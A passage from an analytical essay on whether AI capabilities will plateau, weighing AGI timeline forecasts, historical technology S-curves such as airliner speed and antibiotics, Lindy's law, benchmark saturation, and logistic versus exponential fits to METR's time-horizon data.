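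This formula has no ceiling, so it cannot produce a plateau, however long the doubling time. If AI could never speed up engineers more than tenfold, the milestone would never arrive, but the method excludes that possibility by assumption. The fuller model includes a logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, but the forecasters set its ceiling above 100% because they think AI will eventually be able to do all of them. They were encouraged that three ways of setting up the model gave similar dates. This agreement gives little reason to think the trends will hold, though it is some evidence about timing if they do.

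The forecasters allow for a stall mainly by adjusting their models' results by hand. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for things nobody has thought of.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have changed their forecast dates a lot within a single year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. The group then calculated from METR's November assessment of Anthropic that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by that month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*,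 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The November forecast relies heavily on one study of one company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate falls from twofold to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes models from other companies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, and he warns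 against plans that fail if the crucial events come after 2027.

So far, the group has predicted the direction of progress correctly but somewhat overestimated its speed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the group's scenario predicted. Later data raised this to about 75%. An error of that size delays general AI by months or a few years, which is far too short to count as a plateau.

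### By 2030 or slower

Todd argues that the current pace of progress cannot last unless AI itself changes what is possible. The computing power available for AI is tripling every year, and the research workforce is also growing fast. He expects this growth to continue until at least 2028, after which limits on chip production and electricity, and later on the supply of researchers, would probably slow it.

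AI might remove these limits before they slow progress. If it earned trillions of dollars a year, companies could afford to build many more chip factories and power plants. If it could do research, the shortage of researchers would matter less. Todd expects it to become clear between about 2028 and 2032 whether AI will remove the limits or progress will slow.

He also estimates how much progress would slow if AI fell short. If computing power grew by only 50% a year, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply, it would take five to seven. Even then, progress would not plateau, because ten years would bring as much progress as three to four years used to. On METR's older trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, the horizon would grow 30- to 115-fold over that decade.

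Todd describes one way a plateau could happen when he sets out the best case against his own view. AI might become superhuman at checkable tasks but stay poor at long, messy ones, and most professional jobs include a lot of messy work. If coding is half of a software engineer's work, then even a tenfold speed-up in coding only about doubles what the engineer gets done. Once AI had automated all the checkable computer work, its revenue would stop growing. Free open-weight models would catch up with the frontier and push down prices, and companies would find it harder to pay for the research needed to make AI better at messy work.

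Todd answers that AI is already improving quickly at longer and messier work, though from a lower starting point. His very rough estimate is a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives in the next few years and a 30% chance that it arrives more slowly but before 2036. The remaining 30% includes a long period in which AI automates a good deal but life otherwise looks fairly normal. He assumes no major pause, and says these figures can easily shift by 25 percentage points from day to day.

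### Why the forecast has a near peak and a long tail

If Todd is right about inputs, the chance of reaching AGI in any given year is highest soon and falls later. Nobody knows how much more computing power and research AGI requires. Suppose that each doubling of these inputs is equally likely to turn out to be enough. The chance of success per year, *h*, is then proportional to the growth rate of inputs, and the probability that AGI has not arrived by year *T* is

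$$S(T)=\exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the chance of AGI is 15% a year from 2027 to 2030, while inputs triple annually. If inputs then grow by only 50% a year, they take 2.7 times as long to double, and the yearly chance drops to about 6%. The probability of no AGI is 52% at the end of 2030 and 36% at the end of 2036, and doesn't fall to 10% until 2058. If inputs kept tripling instead, it would be 20% at the end of 2036 and 10% by 2041.

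The slowdown therefore produces a long tail of decades in which AGI remains possible but isn't especially likely in any one year. A plateau of non-general AI belongs in this tail, since it can last only if the boom of the late 2020s does not produce AGI. During a strict plateau, the yearly chance of AGI would fall close to zero and stay there until someone found a new method.

### What current forecasts count as AGI

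Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in October that he expects AGI in two to three years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he has also proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether an AI that knew only the science of 1911 could derive general relativity. This is a high standard, since most people would fail the test.

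His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard for AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* defines minimal AGI as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%. He expects full AGI, which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033.

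Some people who think language models lack something essential still expect AGI soon. Todd notes that in 2025 LeCun called AGI "several years" away. In December 2025, Patel argued that AI would need a breakthrough in continual learning, but Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Other forecasters expect AGI to take much longer. According to 80,000 Hours, the most influential argument against near-term AGI is probably Ege Erdil's *The case for multidecade AI timelines*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Erdil nevertheless expects AI to transform society. Todd also finds that every group of experts has moved its forecasts much earlier in the past few years, and that many sceptics now expect AGI within 20 years.

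Forecasts of slow progress have done badly lately. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to discount slow forecasts for the next few years, but a weaker reason to dismiss a long tail, because 18 months of fast progress cannot show what happens when the growth of inputs slows.

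### A late date does not imply a plateau

Someone can expect AGI in 2050 without expecting progress to stop at any point. If AGI requires some measure of AI capability to double 12 times from its level at the end of 2026, doubling every two years would produce AGI at the end of 2050. AGI would also arrive then if capability doubled every year until the end of 2028, stood still for 12 years and then doubled every year again.

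A late date for AGI does not directly support a forecast of a plateau, because a survey that asked only for that date could not distinguish these two futures. Yet at the end of 2036, AI would be 32 times as capable as today on the steady path and only 4 times as capable on the path with a plateau. Safety researchers on the steady path would have to keep testing new abilities throughout. With a plateau, they could study much the same systems for 12 years, but would then face a sudden return to rapid progress.

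### How much probability is left for no AGI before 2037

A ten-year plateau of non-general AI starting now would require that nobody builds AGI before 2037. The forecasters do not publish a probability for this, so the last column below gives estimates derived from their other figures.

| Forecast | Milestone | Published figures | Derived chance that it does not arrive before 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
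| Kokotajlo, August | Automated coder | 90% by April 2030 | Under 10% |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | 80% by January 2035, 90% by January 2050 | 17–18% |
| Lifland, August | Automated coder | 50% by January 2030, 90% by October 2070 | 25–38% |
| 80,000 Hours, October | Transformative AI | 70% before 2036 | A little under 30% |

The higher figure for Halstead and Lifland assumes a constant yearly chance between the two published dates, while the lower assumes the chance falls in proportion to the time since the forecast. The estimate for 80,000 Hours treats all of Todd's last 30% as later than 2035 and allows for a small chance of success in 2036.

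The first three rows need adjusting before they can be read as AGI forecasts. An automated coder would probably come before AGI, so the chance of no AGI by 2037 is higher than the chance of no automated coder by then. The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, but regulation or a war could delay it. In November, however, all three forecasters moved their dates earlier.

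These numbers are upper limits on the probability of a ten-year plateau, and they also include cases where progress is slow and steady but doesn't reach AGI in time. On Todd's figures, a plateau that started now could have a probability of at most about 30%. One that started in 2030 would be even less likely, because AGI would have to stay out of reach until 2040.

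## What past technologies show about S-curves

The forecasters' figures imply at most about a 30% chance of a ten-year plateau starting now. Past technologies provide a separate check on that estimate. Many leveled off, some for half a century, but often for reasons other than physical limits, and a limit on one method often did not limit the whole field.

### Aircraft speed

Airliners are the usual example of a technology that stopped improving. According to AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?*, cruising speed doubled with the Ford Tri-Motor of the 1920s, doubled again with the DC-3 of the 1930s and nearly doubled again with the piston airliners of the late 1940s. The first jet airliner, introduced in 1952, cruised at about 500 mph, according to NASA's *Golden Era of Aeronautics, Part One* (2012). The Boeing 707, a mainstay of the 1960s, reached 525 knots, or 604 mph. Airliners in 2009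 were slightly slower, at 480 to 510 knots, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*.

Airliner speeds stopped rising because of cost. Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor at MIT, explains that faster planes burn more fuel per passenger, and that modern engines save fuel by moving more air at a lower speed. Faster passenger flight was physically possible, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which left Concorde with few routes.

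Governments did not foresee the plateau in airliner speed. According to Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, supersonic projects were under way in Europe, the Soviet Union and the United States less than a decade into the jet age. The company blames the plateau on the bans and those early, inefficient designs. It has an interest in that explanation, because it plans to launch a supersonic airliner in 2029 (ASME, *Pushing the Limits of Flight*).

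If stronger models cost much more to run, most customers might settle for cheaper ones, as airlines settled for slower planes. But demand for better AI is less likely to run out than demand for faster planes was. A faster plane only gets passengers to the same airport sooner, while a more capable model can do work that a weaker one cannot do at all.

The record for the fastest aircraft passed through several technologies, each with its own limit. Science News' *600 Miles per Hour Is Limit of Speed for Present Planes* (1932) was right about propeller planes, none of which has ever set an official record that fast. But a jet passed 600 mph only 13 years later. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet raised it by 19 years' worth of progress at once. From then until 1965 it rose by 129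 mph a year.

After that, the speed record almost stopped rising. The SR-71, an American spy plane whose engines worked partly like ramjets at top speed, reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976, which is still the record for a crewed jet according to Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records*. Engineers knew how to go faster, since the rocket-powered X-15, launched from a bomber, had flown twice as fast in 1967. But missiles and satellites had taken over much of the work that might have justified a faster plane, and nobody wanted to pay for one.

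Growth on a logistic curve slows well before the ceiling, but the airspeed record rose fastest in the decade before it flattened. A handful of record flights is thin evidence, but it suggests that rapid progress in AI today does not rule out a plateau soon afterwards. The record is also a good precedent for Todd's argument that researchers keep finding new methods, though someone has to fund the next one.

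### Antibiotics and computer chips

Most antibiotic classes in use today date from about 1940 to the early 1960s. Researchers screened soil microbes for substances that kill bacteria, and found streptomycin in 1943 and chloramphenicol in 1947. Later screens mostly found known substances. Almost no new class reached patients between the early 1960s and 2000.

Antibiotic discovery first slowed for biological reasons, and weak demand then made it harder to restart. Doctors prescribe antibiotics for days rather than years and hold new ones in reserve, so sales are low. Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following year. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria, but few people expected the supply of new antibiotics to dry up.

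Antibiotic discovery is the most discouraging precedent for anyone counting on a new method to arrive in time. From 1995 to 2001, GlaxoSmithKline tried to find antibiotics by starting from bacterial genomes, and 70 large screening campaigns produced five leads. AI research has two advantages over drug discovery. Experiments usually take days or weeks, while clinical trials take years, and developers can build most improvements into the next model.

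Computer chips levelled off in clock speed but kept improving on another measure. In 1990 a fast Intel processor ran at 33 MHz, or 33 million cycles a second. By 2004 a fast one ran at 3.8 GHz, more than a hundred times faster. Twenty years later the fastest desktop chips reached only about 6 GHz.

For decades, each new generation of smaller transistors used proportionally less power. This stopped in the mid-2000s, and faster chips became too hot to cool cheaply. Pat Gelsinger of Intel had warned in 2001 that chips would soon produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor, but Intel still expected to sell 10 GHz processors by around 2010.

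Manufacturers responded by putting more processors on each chip. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022, which many companies used to train AI, had 80 billion on a piece of silicon about seven times as large. Clock speed had stalled, but programs that could split their work into parallel parts, such as neural networks, kept getting faster. Similarly, gains from pretraining could level off while reinforcement learning or inference compute kept improving AI.

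Engineers could foresee the heat problem because they understood transistors. AI researchers have less basis for predicting similar limits because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, theory only partly explains scaling laws.

### How long technologies stand still

Famous cases cannot show how common long plateaus are. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) studied a broader sample of 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. For each technology, they tracked the best product on sale and counted any improvement, however small, as a step. Progress mostly came in jumps with flat stretches between them.

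Only four of the 25 technologies had an average wait of ten years or more between steps: incandescent bulbs (19.7 years), gas-discharge lamps (14.0), optical disks (10.8) and arc lamps (10.1). The average for magnetic storage was 1.25 years. Newer technologies generally had shorter waits, so a ten-year standstill in AI would be unusual by this standard. It would be even more unusual if it covered everything AI does, since Sood and colleagues followed a single measure for each technology.

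Their forecasting test is less encouraging for people who extrapolate trends. They fitted several models to the earlier data and used them to predict the last five years. Among models that used only the performance record, exponential growth had a median error of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale and the logistic curve 0.27. Predicting no change did better than both, at 0.24. Their own model of steps and waits did best, at 0.20. They also found that technologies in general do not follow Moore's law, the claim that chip performance doubles at regular intervals.

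### The AI winters

AI research has had two long slumps, known as AI winters. Historians usually date the first from 1974 to 1980. Early researchers had predicted machines as intelligent as people within a generation, but methods that solved small problems failed on larger ones because the number of combinations to search grew too fast. In 1966 an American committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Governments lost patience. Britain stopped funding AI at most universities, and the American military cut its support.

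Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, ended that winter in the early 1980s. One of them saved the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million over six years. Japan announced an ambitious national computing project, and Britain began funding AI again in response.

The second winter began in 1987 and lasted until about 2000. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and made absurd mistakes on unusual inputs. Cheaper general-purpose computers also caught up with the specialised machines that ran AI software, and the half-billion-dollar market for those machines collapsed within a year. This time researchers had foreseen the downturn. At a 1984 panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), they discussed the fear that expectations were too high and would "eventually result in disaster". Confidence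 returned slowly as programs that learned from data proved useful, and the present boom began around 2012 with neural networks trained on graphics processors.

Funding and the field's reputation slumped in both AI winters, but research continued, so neither was a plateau in the strict sense. The historian Thomas Haigh points out that the main American association of AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, in the middle of the second winter.

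The present boom also depends on high expectations, and investors could withdraw as governments once did. But in 1974 a few public agencies paid for most AI research and could end it with a few decisions. AI companies now have paying customers as well as investors, and those customers would still find the existing models useful after a crash.

### Why factories were slow to electrify

Electric power in factories is the standard example of a technology that spread long after it first worked. New York and London had power stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. *General Purpose Technologies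 and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that the share rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to machines on several floors. Scrapping a plant that still worked was rarely profitable, so many owners used electric motors to turn the old shafts. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings, and stop one section without stopping the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole change from 1880 to 1930.

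For about three decades, the output that American manufacturers got from a given amount of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Electricity was one cause. Employers also had more reason to use labour well, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and, after 1920, the hourly industrial wage, adjusted for inflation, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier.

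These figures describe diffusion, so we cannot use them to predict whether AI's capabilities will level off. They do show that flat productivity is poor evidence that a technology, including AI, has plateaued. David (2000) argues in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that such transitions need new skills, organisations and regulations, and typically take "decades, rather than years". He adds that early enthusiasm often gives way to dismissal before the benefits arrive.

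Firms probably have to redesign their work around AI, much as factory owners did around electric motors. But they can rent a model over the internet without replacing a building, and they can use it to help with the redesign. Both differences should make AI spread faster than electricity did.

### Plateaus forecast too early

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) collects cases where forecasters predicted a plateau too early (a sigmoid is an S-curve). Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed growth in new solar power levelling off almost at once, but growth continued. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to flatten, but in many countries they kept falling. Alexander's third case is a curve that researchers at Wharton fitted to METR's time horizons.

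Alexander accepts that all such growth must end, but argues that forecasters tend to predict it will level off right around the time they make their forecast. The solar and birth-rate cases support this well, though the energy agency presents its figures as scenarios under given policies. The cases are less useful for judging how often plateaus arrive, because he chose only forecasts that predicted one too soon. Forecasts of supersonic airliners and 10 GHz Intel processors made the opposite error, and nobody has counted which kind is more common.

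### Lindy's law

For people who know nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing will probably last about as long again as it already has. A short derivation gives his numbers. Suppose a trend is *a* years old and will last *T* years in total. If we come across it at a random moment, *a/T* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend will last more than *f* further years if *T* is greater than *a* + *f*, which means that *a/T* is less than *a*/(*a* + *f*). The probability is therefore

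$$P(\text{more than } f \text{ further years})=\frac{a}{a+f}$$

Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it lasts more than two further years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The same formula can illustrate how long a plateau might last. A plateau that had lasted one year would have a 1/11 chance (about 9%) of lasting ten more. After five years, the chance would be 1/3. The formula can't usefully predict the length of a plateau that has not begun, because an age of zero makes the probability zero.

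*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the law can hold even if things don't become sturdier with age. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but we don't know what that chance is. Each year it survives is evidence that the chance is low. If we start out thinking every chance up to some maximum is equally likely, the trend's probability of survival follows almost the same formula as the law. On this account, seven good years for AI are a reason to expect an eighth, even though they don't help cause it.

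Ord also shows that the law has several incompatible versions. In general the probability is (*a*/(*a* + *f*)) raised to the power *α*, where *α* depends on what we assume about remaining lifetimes.

| Assumption | *α* | Seven-year trend ends within two years | One-year plateau lasts ten more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median remaining life is three times the age | 1/2 | 12% | 30% |
| Median remaining life equals the age | 1 | 22% | 9% |
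| Average remaining life equals the age | 2 | 40% | 0.8% |

Alexander describes the law in terms of both the average and the median, but his 22% comes from the median version.

### Objections to the rule

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, finds a gap in the derivation. The ratio of a trend's age to its total duration, *a/T*, is equally likely to take any value only while we don't know the trend's age. Once we know it, the prediction depends on how long things of that kind usually last. The formula ignores this, so it would give a 60-year-old an even chance of reaching 120.

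Caves made the point by offering a bet to Richard Gott, the physicist who popularised the rule. He listed his colleagues' dogs and, for each of the six that were over ten years old, offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets. Caves concludes that the rule is appropriate only when we can't identify a natural time scale. AI has several, including the time it takes to build a data centre or a chip factory. Alexander would accept much of this, since he prefers a detailed model of AI progress to Lindy's law when one is available.

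The rule has had some success. Gott applied it to 44 plays running in New York in 1993, and Ord reports that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the rule's 95% range. But that range is wide, with the remaining time running from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For a seven-year trend, that is between about nine weeks and 273 years.

The Lindy effect's best guess, that a technology is halfway through its life, gives only a rough estimate of how long it will last. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* considers the wheeled changing huts that bathers used from about 1735 to the early 1920s. Someone who made this guess at a random moment in that period would have estimated the huts' total lifespan to within 25% only about a quarter of the time. The same is true of anything with a beginning and an end, because the guess is that close only in the middle quarter of its life.

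The choice of starting date also matters. If the AI trend began with the neural networks of 2012, it is 14 years old and has a 12.5% chance of ending within two years. If the relevant trend is reinforcement learning for reasoning, which took off in 2024, the chance is 50%. A plateau poses another problem, because people would start asking how long it will last as soon as progress seemed to stop, rather than at a random point during it.

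Ord also notes that the law fails if the yearly risk of ending rises exponentially, as the risk of death does for older people. Greater age then means less time remaining. AI progress may be like this, because each year of growth in computing power brings it closer to the limits on chips and electricity.

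## Whether benchmarks and capability trends are levelling off

Test results are more direct evidence about a plateau than Lindy's law, which uses only the age of a trend. But results can flatten either because AI has stopped improving or because the test no longer measures improvement.

Most results come from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Once models get nearly everything right, scores cannot rise much further, even if the models keep improving.

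### When a benchmark stops separating models

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is for benchmarks to level off. They gathered benchmarks from AI developers' reports and highly cited papers, and kept 60 text-only ones with clear scoring and recent results. They call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level the test allows. If the scores are that close but still far below that level, they call the benchmark stagnated.

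Their index compares the best model with the fifth best:

$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The denominator is the standard error of the gap between them, roughly the gap that chance in the choice of questions would produce. If the observed gap is small by comparison, *R* is close to 0 and *S* is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues count an *S* of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

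The effective number of questions, *n*eff, is the square root of the actual number. A few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and without this adjustment their standard errors would be tiny and they would hardly ever count as saturated. A benchmark with 2,500 questions has an effective size of 50, which gives these results for two invented cases:

| Best score | Fifth-best score | Standard error of the gap | *R* | *S* |
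|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 90% | 5.7 points | 0.35 | 0.885 |
| 32% | 30% | 9.2 points | 0.22 | 0.954 |

The second benchmark is mostly unsolved but has the higher index, because luck affects scores more when they are closer to 50%. The index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it does not measure how much of a test remains unsolved. A high index can therefore mean either that a test is nearly solved or that progress on it has stalled.

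Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. That proportion depends heavily on the square-root rule. If the calculation used all 2,500 questions, the index in the first invented case would drop from 0.885 to 0.002, and the difference between the two models would be significant on an ordinary test. When Akhtar and colleagues tried other rules for the effective size, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but fewer than a quarter kept the same saturation category. So "nearly half" is a rough figure, and their ranking is more reliable.

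The index also describes a single moment, so five companies could tie on a benchmark every year while all of their models improved. A high index shows that the leaders are close together, which might be due to competition, but it doesn't show whether their models are improving.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together, however, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The 43% matters more for the question of a plateau, because it means that many tests stop distinguishing between the best models within two years.

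Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference. If models did well mainly because they had seen the answers in training, private benchmarks should have been less saturated too. But this is weak evidence against that explanation, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

### Tests that started moving again

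Stagnation on a benchmark is closer to what a real plateau would look like, but it has been a poor predictor of future progress. Akhtar and colleagues note that stagnated benchmarks have begun to distinguish between models again after methods changed, such as when models that reason or use tools arrived.

The first version of ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of puzzle tests, is a clear example of an apparent plateau that ended. GPT-3 solved none of its puzzles in 2020, and four years later GPT-4o solved only about 5%. In mid-2024, these results would have supported a forecast that language models had reached their limit on unfamiliar puzzles. Then in December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored about 76%. The limit turned out to apply only to models that answered without working through the problem first.

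Faulty tests can also make scores level off while capabilities are still improving. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests check their fixes. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. Scores also increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the same software projects in training, so a rise in scores could be as misleading as a plateau.

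### A logistic curve for the time horizon

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, which makes it better suited to detecting a plateau. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, counts their Wharton curve among the plateaus forecast too early, but they presented it to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast.

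One paper fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. If that were right, gains would have stopped accelerating eight months before the paper came out.

The result Ge and colleagues got depends on how they measured errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in minutes. If a curve gives GPT-4 twice its measured horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 10% more than its measured 138 minutes, the squared errors in minutes are 29 and 190. The 10% error on GPT-5 then counts more than six times as much as the factor-of-two error on GPT-4. In logarithms, the GPT-4 error counts about 50 times as much as the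 GPT-5 error.

The 2025 models therefore almost completely determine the shape of the Wharton curve. Its mean squared error was 27, so it typically missed by about five minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. An error of five minutes is small relative to GPT-5's time horizon but nearly as long as GPT-4's.

A logarithmic scale suits these data better, because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with its length. METR gave 95% intervals of 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. Both intervals run from about half the estimate to about double. Ge and colleagues concede that comparing errors in minutes is unfair to METR's curve, which METR fitted in a different way. They also tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

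### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

A logistic curve can be written in terms of the exponential that it follows at the start. If *E* is the value that the exponential would have reached and *L* is the ceiling, the logistic curve is at

$$f=\frac{E}{1+E/L}$$

While *E* is much smaller than *L*, the denominator is close to 1, so the ceiling has almost no effect. The table shows three futures in which the underlying exponential is two hours today and doubles every seven months.

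| Ceiling | Horizon today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 hours | 18 hours |
| 200 hours | 2.0 hours | 19 hours | 107 hours |
| None | 2.0 hours | 22 hours | 232 hours |

The horizons differ by about 10% today, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for any one model, but they differ more than twelvefold four years from now.

### How the Wharton curve did

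We can test the curve because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's measurements at the time put o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, released in July, at 109. The curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had apparently passed that level before the paper appeared, with an estimate of 289 minutes on the same set of tasks. But the interval for that estimate started at 110 minutes, so the result did not rule out the ceiling.

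Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, was a harder test, but that figure comes from METR's larger January task set. The change of tasks alone had raised the horizon by 29% for o3 and by 55% for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by the same percentages puts it between 4.3 and 5.2 hours. The 95% interval that Cotra reports for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, slightly above the adjusted ceiling, so the simple logistic curve had failed within weeks of publication.

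*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, still claims that the inflection point has passed.

### Two curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also offered a more elaborate model, which is harder to dismiss. They think pretraining drove the early exponential growth and then levelled off, while reasoning kept the overall trend going. Their formula for the horizon *h* is

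$$h(t)=\gamma_1\,b(t)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\,r(t)\bigr)$$

where *b* is the ability of the base model, *r* is the contribution of reasoning, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each matters. Both *b* and *r* follow logistic curves, and *r* counts only for models that developers have trained to reason. The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

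They multiply the two parts because reasoning is of little use without a good base model and makes a good one much more useful. They also prove that the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection. New technologies could keep the product growing for a long time, but each would have to arrive before the previous one stopped adding growth.

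The theorem does not match recent data very well. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' proportional growth rates, and a logistic curve's proportional growth rate only falls, so a product of logistic curves should take longer and longer to double. In METR's figures from January 2026, however, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth in the formula that Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up for a while, because the "1 +" lets reasoning contribute nothing at first and a great deal later. This part of the model explains the acceleration, but the theorem leaves it out.

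The fitted model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, when the fitted model begins to flatten. The exponential starts from 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and doubles every 196 days, so it reaches about 6.4 hours in July. Reasoning would then be about halfway to its limit and base models most of the way to theirs, so the overall ceiling should be a little more than twice 6.4 hours, well under 20 hours.

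By November the best AI systems could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is at least twice the ceiling in Ge and colleagues' model, but it was measured on different tasks, and how long those take people is less certain. The evidence against their model is therefore weaker than the evidence against the simple curve. They also say that progress will plateau only if there is no further breakthrough, so they could attribute the extra growth to a new one. To make the model testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

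### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared curves with a stricter test. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, used it to predict the next six months, and measured the error. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. This test is stricter because extra parameters help a curve fit past data much more than they help it predict new data.

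They tried eight curves:

- a single straight line;
- separate lines for reasoning models and other models;
- a straight line that may change slope once;
- five curves that bend upwards, the steepest of which reaches infinity at a finite date.

They applied all eight to four measures of capability. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon. They built the other two themselves, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

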